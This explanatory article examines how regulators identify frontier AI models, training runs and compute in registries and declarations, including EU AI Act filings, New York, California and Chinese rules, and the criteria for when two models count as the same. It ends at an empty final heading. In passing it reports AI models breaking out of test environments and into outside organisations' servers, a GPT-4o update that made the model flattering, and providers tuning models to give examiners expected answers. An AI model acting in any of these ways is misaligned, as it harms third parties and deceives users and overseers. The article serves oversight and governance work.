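# Identifying frontier AI models and training runs in registries and compute declarations

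## The problem of saying which model is meant

In AI regulation, model identification means establishing which model, training run or amount of computing power a document refers to. Developers file information about their most capable models with governments, outside laboratories publish safety tests, and companies report incidents. These documents are of little use to a reader who cannot tell which model they concern.

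Suppose a regulator has three documents. In the first, a developer registers a new language model called Model M. In the second, an outside laboratory reports that it tested "M preview" for its ability to assist cyberattacks and found little to worry about. In the third, the same developer reports that "an internal model" escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's servers. The regulator has to decide whether all three documents concern the same model, but cannot tell from the names. If they do, the laboratory missed something serious, and the public may be using the model that did the damage. If "M preview" was an early version and the internal model is an unregistered successor, the test report covers a version the developer has since replaced, and the incident cannot be linked to any registry entry.

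That case is invented, but real ones arose in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, describes how Claude models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The company named two of the models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5. It called the third "an internal research test model" and said in a footnote that it did not plan to release the model generally. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, involving "an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6", and said the unnamed model was roughly equal to Mythos 5 in capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published between those two disclosures, has a section on models other than "Mythos 5 and Model 2". Readers cannot tell from the label alone whether Model 2 is the research model in the July report.

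OpenAI's wording shifted more. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data sets, to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Anyone who read only that description would have expected the pre-release model to appear at the next product launch. A week later OpenAI explained that it was an internal research prototype never intended for the public. In August OpenAI wrote of an internal-only research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol". None of the three descriptions gives the model a name or number, and readers who link the August description to the earlier two do so because the incident is the same.

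### Weights, runs and compute

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and instructions for calculating with them, called the architecture. Training adjusts the weights. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. Model M has 400 billion weights. It is a dense model, meaning it uses all of its weights for every token, whereas many current models use only some of theirs. At two bytes each, M's weights fill about 800 gigabytes of storage.

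Training sets a model's weights. The software starts with random numbers, feeds in text, measures how far off the model's predictions were, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. A training run is one planned stretch of this computation; M's main run covered 15 trillion tokens. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a run, partly so that they don't lose weeks of work if hardware fails. A long run therefore leaves many checkpoints, each a slightly different model. Fine-tuning then produces a new set of weights through a shorter round of training on selected examples, which teaches the model, for instance, to follow instructions or refuse certain requests.

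Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind computers use for fractions. For a dense model a common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, so M's main run took about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

"Model M" can therefore mean a set of weights, a training run or a compute budget, and these do not correspond one to one. A single run yields many checkpoints, and the weights a developer releases usually come from several runs, since fine-tuning follows the main one. The compute figure is the least specific, because a model half the size of M trained on twice as much text also uses 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some runs use compute but fail, and no one keeps their weights.

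Which of these objects matters depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether a stolen file is Model M needs to identify the weights. An inspector checking what data a model was trained on needs to identify the training run, and a law that applies above a certain number of operations concerns the compute budget. A filing that identifies one object well may identify the others badly or not at all.

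Customers of a commercial model rarely handle the weights. They send requests to a named service. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list the parts of such a service besides the weights: hidden instructions to the model, tools for looking up documents, filters against misuse, settings, serving software and hardware. The provider can change any of these without changing the name.

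### Registries and declarations

A declaration is a developer's statement to an authority about a model, a training run or its compute. A registry is a lasting set of records, kept by a public or other central body, that may include declarations. The filing on Model M is a declaration. It becomes part of a registry once the regulator stores it under a number, keeps it up to date and lets other documents refer to that number. Registration does not by itself make a declaration true, so a wrong parameter count can stay in a registry for years.

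*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes what governments would want from a model registry. It would be a central database of the most capable models, intended partly to help authorities identify exactly which models a rule covers. It would record many details, including the developer's legal identity, a unique name for each version, its size, its training compute and its market status. Existing registries collect less information than this, and different information.

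Software engineers use the term "model registry" for something else. Convergence Analysis, a research group that surveyed AI regulation in 2024, warns that the term often means a private database in which a company keeps trained models and compares versions. *Gypscie* (2026) describes a system of this kind. The software creates a new version after, say, minor code changes that don't alter the model's structure. It has separate conditions for building a new model, and it treats the same file stored on a second platform as a copy. It also logs the computing job that produced each model and where the file is stored.

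The regulator in the opening case needs something like this but does not have it. The company's database is stored alongside the files it describes, so an engineer who is unsure about an entry can open them. A governance registry usually holds only a description of something on somebody else's computers.

### Where the match goes wrong

A regulator needs three links, any of which can fail. One connects a record to the model it describes, so that the regulator can use a filing to find the weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives an example of the problem. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The documentation does not specify which dated version produced the published results, so an auditor who wants to repeat the tests does not know which version to request.

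The same study covers nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names the fixed version it tested, and only in part, because some of its figures are the highest values across several internal versions. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one in the safety report. One person did the scoring and a co-author then audited the evidence, so small differences between companies should not be given much weight. The finding that no company offers verification is more reliable, because the researchers looked for counterexamples and found only near misses.

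Sometimes a person has a model, perhaps a leaked file or a service under an unfamiliar name, and wants to know which registry entry it belongs to. In August 2026 a model called "Ox Alpha" appeared without a maker's name on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many companies' models. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) reports that within three days investigators had attributed it to the GLM-5.3 line of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, partly from the way it split text into tokens. Three days after that, Zhipu confirmed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. The investigators had the right family, but Flash had an entirely new architecture, which the token evidence could not reveal. Their result would be enough to find the entry in a registry that lists model families, but not in one that lists each model separately.

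Linking one record to another is also a problem, and it is the one the regulator's case began with. Even if the test report and the incident report are both accurate, and each author knows exactly which weights were involved, a reader may be unable to tell from the two documents whether they concern the same weights.

Errors on any of these links are either false matches, which treat two different things as one, or missed matches, which fail to recognise one thing under two descriptions. Product names can cause both. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, so a test of Luna filed under "GPT-5.6" could be mistaken for a test of Sol. The GPT-3 name covered eight models at publication, as McKernon and colleagues recount, and at least fifty by 2024. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1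 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards. A registry that listed them as unrelated products would contain a missed match, at least for questions about the weights, although they do differ in which requests they refuse.

Reducing false matches tends to increase missed matches, and vice versa. A regulator who requires identical files before declaring a match will seldom confuse two models but will often miss a copy that someone has slightly altered. The number of false matches also grows with the size of the registry. If a test wrongly pairs two different models once in a hundred comparisons, checking one unknown model against a registry of 1,000 entries will produce about ten wrong candidates alongside the right one.

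It also matters whether anyone is trying to mislead. Most confusion is unintentional, as when a developer improves a model and keeps the name, or two departments use different labels for one checkpoint. Ristea and Mavroudis treat such routine change as the normal reason a name stops matching the model it was given to. They distinguish it from deliberate concealment, in which a provider alters the system and then tunes the new one to give the old answers to the questions an examiner is likely to ask.

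An identifier that prevents honest confusion may fail completely against deceit. Adding a version number to the filing on Model M would take almost no effort and would clear up most confusion between well-meaning people, but it would not stop a developer from putting M's number on a report about different weights. Even a content hash, a short value computed from a file, proves only which file somebody hashed, and the developer may be serving a different one. A claim that a method "identifies" a model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whom the method is supposed to work against.

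### What depends on it

Some legal duties begin at a threshold. McKernon and colleagues proposed registration for any model trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP or on at least 10¹⁴ tokens, or that uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time. Model M meets none of these thresholds. Suppose the developer trains M's last checkpoint with another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and declares this as a separate project. Each run is below 10²⁶ FLOP, but together they total 1.06 × 10²⁶, so whether the duty applies depends on whether anyone recognises the second run as a continuation of the first.

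Recalling a model can also require identifying copies of its weights. The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would include "recalled" as a possible status for a version. A developer can shut off a model that runs only on its own computers, but if anyone can download the weights, a recall reaches only the copies that somebody recognises, and these may have been renamed.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that knowing which model was involved in an incident can help others decide how to respond. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States took action. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem. Without this information, an authority has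 trouble checking whether the fix worked.

Safety tests are the most common case, and the one where the damage is easiest to overlook. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more flattering and agreeable, then withdrew it within four days, all without changing the model's name. Researchers who had tested GPT-4o the week before could not know whether their findings still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim "unbound" when later parties cannot tell from the name which configuration was tested. An unbound claim may still be true of the configuration that was tested.

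Two proposed remedies are modest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state which of the tested versions, if any, was identical to the one they deployed and, if none was, to estimate the difference in capability. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) recommends that a claim of compliance name the service address and the date of the test, and that someone repeat the test on a schedule, because the provider can replace the model behind that address without notice. If the laboratory and the developer had followed both recommendations, the regulator would know when and where somebody tested "M preview" and whether it was the model that went on sale, but would still not know which model the "internal model" was.

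## What existing registries and declarations ask for

If the regulator with the three documents could see every filing that current law requires from Model M's developer, the most detailed would be those required by the European Union's AI Act, which has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. Such models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, and "downstream providers" are companies that build on it. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, oversees the model rules, while national authorities supervise many of the finished products.

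### The EU documentation form

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation. A voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply, and its *Model Documentation Form* lists the fields. Providers who don't sign the code may document their models in another adequate way.

The form has a field for the model name, defined as "the unique identifier for the model". Its example, Llama 3.1-405B, is a product name with a size attached. The provider chooses the name, and the form involves no central body that issues names or checks for duplicates. The provider also lists the names of the publicly available versions. Model M's developer would write "M" and add any dated versions that customers can request. The developer would list "M preview" only if it regards the preview as public, and would leave out an internal test version.

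A second field, "model authenticity", is for evidence that a model is genuine and comes from the claimed provider. The form suggests a secure hash if the provider distributes files, or the service's web address if it does not. A hash of M's weight files is much stronger evidence, because anyone with a copy of the files can use it to check that the copy matches bit for bit. A service address only shows where to send requests, whichever model answers them. The field is marked "where available", so a provider without such evidence can apparently leave it blank.

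The form covers lineage under "model dependencies". If a model modifies one or more general-purpose models already on the market, the provider names them, with the version where several exist. This identifies the parent when a company fine-tunes a published model, but not when the parent was never put on the market. If M's developer had built M from an unreleased research model, the correct entry would be "N/A".

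The required precision of the numerical fields depends on who receives them. The AI Office would receive M's parameter count to two significant figures, 4.0 × 10¹¹, while national authorities and downstream providers would see only that it lies between 100 and 500 billion. The AI Office would receive the amount of training data as 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, and national authorities would receive it to one significant figure, 2 × 10¹³. Training compute would be 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the AI Office and an order of magnitude for national authorities. For training time, the AI Office would receive the number of calendar days and the days of chip use by type of chip, while national authorities would receive a bracket such as three to six months. Downstream providers do not receive the amount of training data, the training compute or the training time.

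Because of the rounding, two different models can have the same numbers on the forms a national authority sees. For example, a rival's dense model might have 250 billion parameters and 24 trillion training tokens. Its main training run would also have taken about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its form would show the same size bracket, rounded token count and order of magnitude for compute as M's. Only the AI Office's copy would have numbers that distinguish the two models, with 2.5 × 10¹¹ parameters for the rival's and 4.0 × 10¹¹ for M. The national authority would have to rely on the name, the descriptions and the hash, if there was one.

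Neither authority has the form until the AI Office requests it, either on its own initiative or on behalf of a national authority. The AI Office must state a legal basis and a purpose, and it may ask only for the items strictly necessary for the task. The form is therefore closer to a record the developer keeps than to a registry entry. Officials can request Model M's hash if they already suspect that M was involved in an incident, but they cannot identify a leaked file by searching all providers' hashes for a match, because nobody has collected them.

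Downstream providers should get their portion of the form without asking, but that portion leaves out the authenticity field. They learn the model's name, dependencies and size bracket, but not the evidence that would let them confirm which model they have. This is odd, since the companies that install the model most often have a copy to check. The model's provider can still publish the hash.

The hash field is most useful for models whose weights anyone can download, but the Act exempts the providers of many such models from the documentation duty. According to the European Commission's answers to frequent questions, the exemption covers models that have a free and open-source licence and public weights and are not monetised, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. An open model above the compute threshold for systemic risk would still need the form.

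### Notifying the Commission

That threshold triggers the other European filing. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. Model M, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is well above the threshold.

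The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission reads the Act but do not bind providers. They specify two items for the notification: the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider arrived at the estimate, including any approximations. Neither item includes a name, version string or hash, but the Commission also supplies a submission template, so in practice a notification probably includes at least a name.

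The timing makes identification harder than the short list does. Developers reserve computing power long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts and to notify then if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵. M's developer would therefore file before M had any weights to hash, and might use a project name that it later drops. Someone has to connect this filing to the model that goes on sale months afterwards. The compute figure is a poor guide because plans change during training and a different model can have the same figure, as with the rival above.

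One notification may also cover many releases, because the European Commission treats every version a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as the same model. An AI Office official who knows that a model is on file may still not know which version an incident report concerns.

A provider that contests the presumption that its model poses systemic risk gives the Commission more information to identify the model by than a provider that accepts it. A provider that accepts the presumption can send only two items, while the guidelines strongly advise one that contests it to include the architecture, the parameter count, the number of training examples, the training techniques and benchmark results.

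The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer training a model for sale must notify early, but a research prototype it never means to sell seems to fall outside the duty, however much compute it takes. The OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face intrusion closely fits this description. A court might read the definition more narrowly, and the guidelines leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

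Providers send the AI Office their notifications and serious incident reports through one secure platform, EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Signatories of the code also use it to submit safety reports on their most capable models. The platform protects the authenticity of submissions, which shows who sent a document but not whether "M preview" in one document is the same model as "an internal model" in another. If all three kinds of document used the same reference for a model, the AI Office could make the match that the regulator in the opening case could not.

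### What the public can see in Europe

Article 52 also requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. This list would be the closest thing in EU law to a public registry of frontier models. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, contains this requirement but does not link to a list, though one may exist elsewhere. Article 52 does not specify what the list must record about each model, so names alone would satisfy its wording.

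The public does have training-data summaries, which every provider of a general-purpose model must publish. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports what the research group AIAL found when it looked for them as the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Several summaries were hard to find, and it was often unclear which models a summary covered. Google had published a single document for a broad "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", although the models in it differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral had published separate summaries for models in the same family, and these showed real differences, including in the date the model went on the market.

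The count of 20 missing summaries is less certain than the title suggests, and the researchers call their analysis preliminary. They found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for its sibling Sol, and they note that one summary might cover both if OpenAI made Sol from Luna. They decided to count such models separately in future because both are frontier models. Outsiders cannot tell whether Sol's summary is missing without knowing how the two models were trained, which only OpenAI can tell them. The European Commission concedes that determining whether a release is a new model may require non-public details of the training process.

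Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that an AI Office official had found larger providers hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory summary. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks.

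### The United States and China

New York's filing identifies companies. N.Y. General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the developer's identity, every name under which it does business, its principal address, its New York offices and three contact persons. Privately held developers also list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent, along with certain former owners, while publicly traded developers list only holders of at least 50 per cent.

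The section does not require the statement to name any model. There is no field for a version, hash, parameter count or amount of compute, although the state office that receives the statement may prescribe further contents. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the information changes materially or if ownership of a frontier model changes. Even when a change of ownership triggers the new filing, the filing need not identify the model. The public will see a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact persons.

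If an incident report already names the developer, this lets the state know whom to call and who owns the company, but an investigator with an unfamiliar model can't use it to find out whose model it is.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Larger developers also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The report shows that a release happened and what the developer calls it, but the law does not require a hash or a figure for size or compute. Model M would not need a report because the law applies only above 10²⁶ operations.

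The federal government once planned to collect more. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to notify the government of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold no model had reached at the time. According to McKernon and colleagues, if such a model had dangerous dual-use capabilities, its developer also had to report current and planned training, who owned the weights, how the developer protected them, and the results of adversarial tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

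China set up its algorithm registry earlier, under 2021 rules that the government extended in 2022 and 2023. Developers of algorithms that generate content, or that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, file within ten days of publication. According to McKernon and colleagues, the registry's contents include the provider's name, the field of application and a self-assessment report, and its main aim is to manage the effect of generative AI on public opinion. Providers of generative AI services to the Chinese public also go through a separate filing, and the internet regulator publishes the service name, company and filing number for each completed filing. These records are tied to a service, so a company that replaces the model inside a filed service may leave the public entry unchanged.

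### The case for a fuller registry

No government has yet built a searchable set of records describing individual frontier models, which McKernon and colleagues proposed in 2024. They compare AI with other industries, including medical devices. The US database of medical devices records each device's unique identifier, product name, model and version, so that officials can follow it through its whole life. New York's disclosure statement resembles a company register, which has the more basic function of recording an agent on whom a court can serve papers.

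Governments would use the proposed registry to follow what frontier models can do, identify the models that a rule covers, design later rules around particular characteristics, and build expertise among officials. A model would qualify by meeting any one of the three thresholds already applied to Model M: training compute, training tokens, or the number of parameters in use at a time. McKernon and colleagues track all three because each is an imperfect proxy for capability, and good direct tests of capability did not exist. They set the thresholds just above the models of 2024 to spare developers the paperwork for models already in use. As a result, Model M falls outside their registry even though it exceeds the EU threshold more than threefold.

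The proposed entry is more detailed than what New York or California requires. It would include the compute used for training, retraining and post-training, the amount and origin of the data, a high-level description of the architecture, general information about the hardware, and the developer's own test results. If M's developer declared a second run as a separate project, an official could at least see from the retraining record that it started from an existing model.

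Two features meant to reduce developers' work would make the registry less useful for identifying models. Developers could group models into families and update information only for the most capable model in each family on each measurable dimension. The registry might then have no current description of a less capable model involved in an incident. Developers would also review their entries only twice a year, so the registry could miss short-lived versions such as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, which was released and withdrawn within four days.

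A larger gap is that the proposal requires registration before public deployment, so a model that stays inside the company is never registered. This was reasonable in 2024, because the harms that worried regulators came mostly from products. It looks wrong after the incidents of summer 2026, in which unreleased models broke into other companies' systems.

### Arguments against registries

The most common complaint is that frequent or detailed reporting takes engineers away from other work and requires officials to read the reports. McKernon and colleagues accept this and propose to collect only what the registry's purposes require, mostly information that developers already have, in formats that work across countries. The European form recommends 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the whole training process, which suggests that a single filing need not be burdensome. The burden comes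 from repeated filing, because a developer that changes its models every few weeks would have to update its entries just as often. A registry that allows outdated entries to save effort will miss matches.

The need for secrecy is the more serious objection. The details that distinguish one frontier model from another, such as its size, data and training method, are also what competitors would like to know. A leak could help others build a comparable model without the original developer's precautions, or encourage companies to race. The proposal calls for a confidential, secure registry under direct government control. The EU gives each reader only as much precision as that reader is thought to need. But coarse figures can make models harder to tell apart, as the example of the rival with 250 billion parameters shows.

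The objection is much weaker against hashes. Nobody could work out M's size, data or architecture from the hash of its weight files, and computing the hash takes a small fraction of the effort of a single training run. If secrecy is the concern, a registry could collect hashes first and parameter counts later, or never. Current filings are closer to the reverse, since the EU notification specifies compute, while the authenticity evidence is in a form that an authority sees only on request.

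Some developers fear that registration is a first step towards heavier rules. McKernon and colleagues write that they do not intend their proposal as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and they leave out licences and mandatory standards. But they also list measures a registry could make possible later, including licensing, restricted access to the most powerful models and compulsory off switches, so developers have some reason to be wary. A better defence is that each of those measures would need its own decision, and that a government without a registry could still adopt them but would know less about which models they would affect.

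Registration can also create false confidence. Customers may assume that someone has checked a registered model, when the government may have only stored the developer's own description. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a registry may be inaccurate unless developers who ignore it face consequences, and they propose fines set as a share of annual turnover. New York's penalty for failing to file or to correct false information is milder, at 1,000 dollars a day on top of any other liability. That adds up to 365,000 dollars over a full year, a small sum for a company able to train a frontier model.

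The proposal relies mainly on business customers for enforcement, requiring them to verify that any frontier model they use is on the registry. This assumes that customers can tell which entry describes the model they are using, but the companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined give them no way to verify even the link between a model and its safety report. A customer could confirm that "Model M" is registered while actually using a different model.

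The contents of these filings compare as follows.

| Filing | What names the model | What describes the weights, run or compute | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | Provider's own name for the model; names of public versions; earlier marketed models it modifies | Hash or service address "where available"; parameters, tokens, training time, compute | Authorities on request, at different precision; downstream providers get part of it, without the authenticity evidence |
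| EU Article 52 notification | No name among the items in the guidelines | Estimated compute to two significant figures; method of estimation | European Commission |
| New York disclosure statement (from 2027) | No model named; developer, owners and contacts only | No field in the statute | State office; list of developers is public |
| California SB 53 report | The release that the report concerns | Release date, languages, kinds of output | Public |
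| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Training activities, ownership and protection of weights, test results | Federal government |
| China's algorithm registry | Provider and field of application | Self-assessment report | Chinese authorities |
| Proposal by McKernon and colleagues | Unique name for each version, grouped in families | Parameters; compute for training, retraining and post-training; data; architecture; hardware | National government, in confidence |

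## When two models count as the same model

Most of these filings concern "a model", so someone has to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Suppose M's developer compresses M, retrains it a little and sells the result with new filters against misuse. Depending on what "the same model" means, the developer might have to submit a new filing to the authorities for each change, one for all three, or none.

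### Four criteria

People use at least four criteria to decide whether two models are the same, often without specifying which. The strictest requires the files that hold their weights to be identical bit for bit. A second requires identical behaviour, meaning that the models compute the same next-token probabilities for every input. Nobody can try every input, so in practice a tester compares the models on a sample of questions and decides how much difference to tolerate.

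A third criterion is lineage. Two sets of weights have the same lineage if both come from the same pre-training run, the long first run that gives a model its general abilities, even if the weights were later trained further or edited. A fourth criterion is the product. Two models are the same product if a company offers them to users under one name.

No two of these criteria always give the same result, as three examples show. If the developer saves M in a different file format, the bits change while the behaviour, lineage and product stay the same. If the developer fine-tunes M to be more agreeable and keeps the name, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the behaviour changes while the lineage and product stay the same. If another company sells an unchanged copy of M under its own brand, the product is different but the lineage is the same.

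Two models with bit-for-bit identical weights, run with the same architecture and software, behave the same apart from small numerical differences between chips. They almost certainly share a lineage too, since two separate training runs would not arrive at the same 400 billion numbers by chance. If the weights differ, the models may or may not behave the same or share a lineage.

### Six hard cases

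Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. At four bits each, M's weights would fill about 200 gigabytes instead of 800. Rounding the weights changes nearly all of them, so the copy fails the test of identical bits. It usually behaves much like M but performs somewhat worse. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, warn that quantisation may also narrow the range of tasks a model can do. A provider can serve a quantised copy under the original name, so customers may not know they have one.

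M's developer and another company can fine-tune M in the same way on the same data. Both fine-tunes change the weights and behaviour but keep the lineage. Only the product criterion separates them, since the developer may keep M's name and the other company usually won't.

Merging combines the weights of two models, most simply by averaging each pair of corresponding numbers. If both parents are fine-tunes of M, the merged model has M's lineage. If one parent comes from a different pre-training run, the merged model descends from two runs, and the lineage criterion fails. If one shared ancestor were enough for sameness, the merged model would be the same as both M and the other parent, although those two share no ancestor. A registry can avoid this contradiction by giving the merged model its own entry and listing both parents.

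Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A student of M with 40 billion parameters has none of M's weights and may have had its own pre-training run, so by the definition above it has a different lineage. But an investigator tracing how a dangerous ability spread would want to know that M was the teacher. A registry could count teachers as ancestors, as long as it recorded them separately from models whose weights the developer reused.

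Different safeguards or system instructions do not change the model's weights. System instructions are text that the provider places before the user's message, so they change the input. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the model as unchanged when it is given better prompts or added tools, when its answers are chosen in a different way, or when a chatbot remembers facts about its user. The user can still notice a large difference, so anyone judging behaviour has to specify whether they mean the weights or the service.

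| Changed version of M | Same bits? | Same behaviour? | Same lineage? | Same product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | No | Close, usually somewhat worse | Yes | If the provider keeps the name |
| Fine-tune by M's developer | No | No | Yes | If the developer keeps the name |
| Fine-tune by another company | No | No | Yes | Usually not |
| Merge of M and another model | No | No | Fully, if both parents descend from M's run; otherwise in part | Usually not |
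| Smaller model distilled from M | No | Similar on some tasks, usually weaker overall | No, unless teachers count as ancestors | Usually not |
| M with different safeguards or instructions | Yes | Yes for the weights, not for the service | Yes | If the provider keeps the name |

### Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's release of September 2026 is a real example of the last row. The company's announcement, quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, and the system card both describe the two as one model. The card specifies that they are two configurations "sharing identical model weights". They are still separate products, because anyone can use Fable but only vetted customers can use Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also had the same underlying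 model.

The two services behave differently on cybersecurity. When Fable's filters flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. The filters fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks and published no separate results for it. Mythos, tested with its safeguards off, produced working exploits for the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts. Fable therefore resembles Opus 4.8 more than Mythos on these tasks, even though it shares its weights with Mythos and not with Opus 4.8.

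A single conversation with Fable can contain answers from more than one model. In one of its audits, Anthropic sent blocked cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and blocked requests about biology or AI research to Claude Opus 5. An incident report that names only "Fable 5.1" may therefore concern text that another model produced.

The name "Mythos 5.1" is also imprecise. The cyber tests used it with safeguards off, while the audit used it with every filter except the cyber ones. Anthropic also reports a manipulation test on a "helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1", which has no safeguards. This variant's weights probably differ from the released ones, because Anthropic describes it as a separate version that exists during training. The name therefore probably covers two sets of weights, one of which also has another name. Anthropic does label which configuration each test used, so a careful reader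 can avoid much of the confusion.

Anthropic is right to call Mythos and Fable the same model if it means that they have identical weights or a shared lineage. A test of Mythos is good evidence of what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past Fable's filters, but poor evidence of what an ordinary Fable customer will get.

### The Commission's lifecycle rule

The European Commission uses lineage to decide whether a model is still the same model after its own provider changes it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run, not with any smaller experimental runs before it. All later development by the provider, or by someone working on its behalf, belongs to the same model, whether before or after release. The Commission says it chose this broad reading because techniques such as distillation, quantisation and merging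 make it difficult to say where one model ends.

Under this rule, a half-trained checkpoint of M, the released M and the developer's quantised copy all count as the same model. So do Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, despite their different names.

Two of the hard cases remain unclear. The Commission mentions distillation as a way of developing "a model", which suggests that a student the developer distills from its own model M could count as the same model as M. But if the student had a large pre-training run of its own, the same rule would seem to make it a new model. A merge of models from two runs is also unclear, because the rule does not specify which run takes precedence.

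A company that modifies another developer's model M becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes M's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's main indicator of such a change is the compute spent on it. A large enough fine-tune can therefore count as part of M if M's developer does it, but as another company's model if that company does it. This makes sense as a way to assign responsibility, though it would be a strange definition of identity. The Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large outside changes will affect systemic risk. If a customer fine-tunes M through the developer's own service, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the change.

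The AI Act has a separate test for finished products, which it calls AI systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system designed for a low-risk use and then repurposed for a high-risk one. New duties can apply even if the weights do not change. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that this test cannot simply be applied to general-purpose models, because they have no single intended purpose that could change.

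### Families and versions

McKernon and colleagues start from how American regulators register medicines. Drugs with the same active ingredient that differ only in strength can share an entry, while a drug that the body absorbs differently needs its own. In their AI registry, versions in the same model family would share an entry, and developers would identify the most capable versions on four dimensions: size, total training compute, amount of training data, and specific dangerous capabilities.

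A new version would need a full submission if it exceeded the family's previous best on any dimension by, for example, 20 per cent. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. M is too small for the registry, but if it were covered, a new version would need a full submission if it exceeded 480 billion parameters, 4.32 × 10²⁵ FLOP or 18 trillion tokens. For a quantised copy or a light fine-tune of M, the developer would report only the name, unless a fine-tune sharply raised a dangerous capability.

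The limits depend on which earlier version the registry compares each new version with. The proposal, read literally, uses the previous most capable one. A developer who added 19 per cent more compute each time would then double M's original figure, reaching 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after four versions, without crossing the limit. The twice-yearly review might catch this, but comparing each version with the last one the developer described in full would be simpler.

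The time limits are also inconsistent. McKernon and colleagues would require a full submission for a version released some time after the first registration, for example three years, but they would also require a new family after more than two years. A version old enough to meet the three-year limit would already have to be in a new family.

Unlike the Commission, McKernon and colleagues do not require the members of a family to come from one pre-training run. Developers could therefore put nearly all their models into a single family to save paperwork. To counter this, they propose holding every version to the strictest duties that apply to any of them, and requiring the same security and degree of openness throughout. This discourages developers from grouping a small, harmless model with a dangerous one, but does little to stop them from grouping several similar frontier models, which are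 the ones an investigator is most likely to confuse.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

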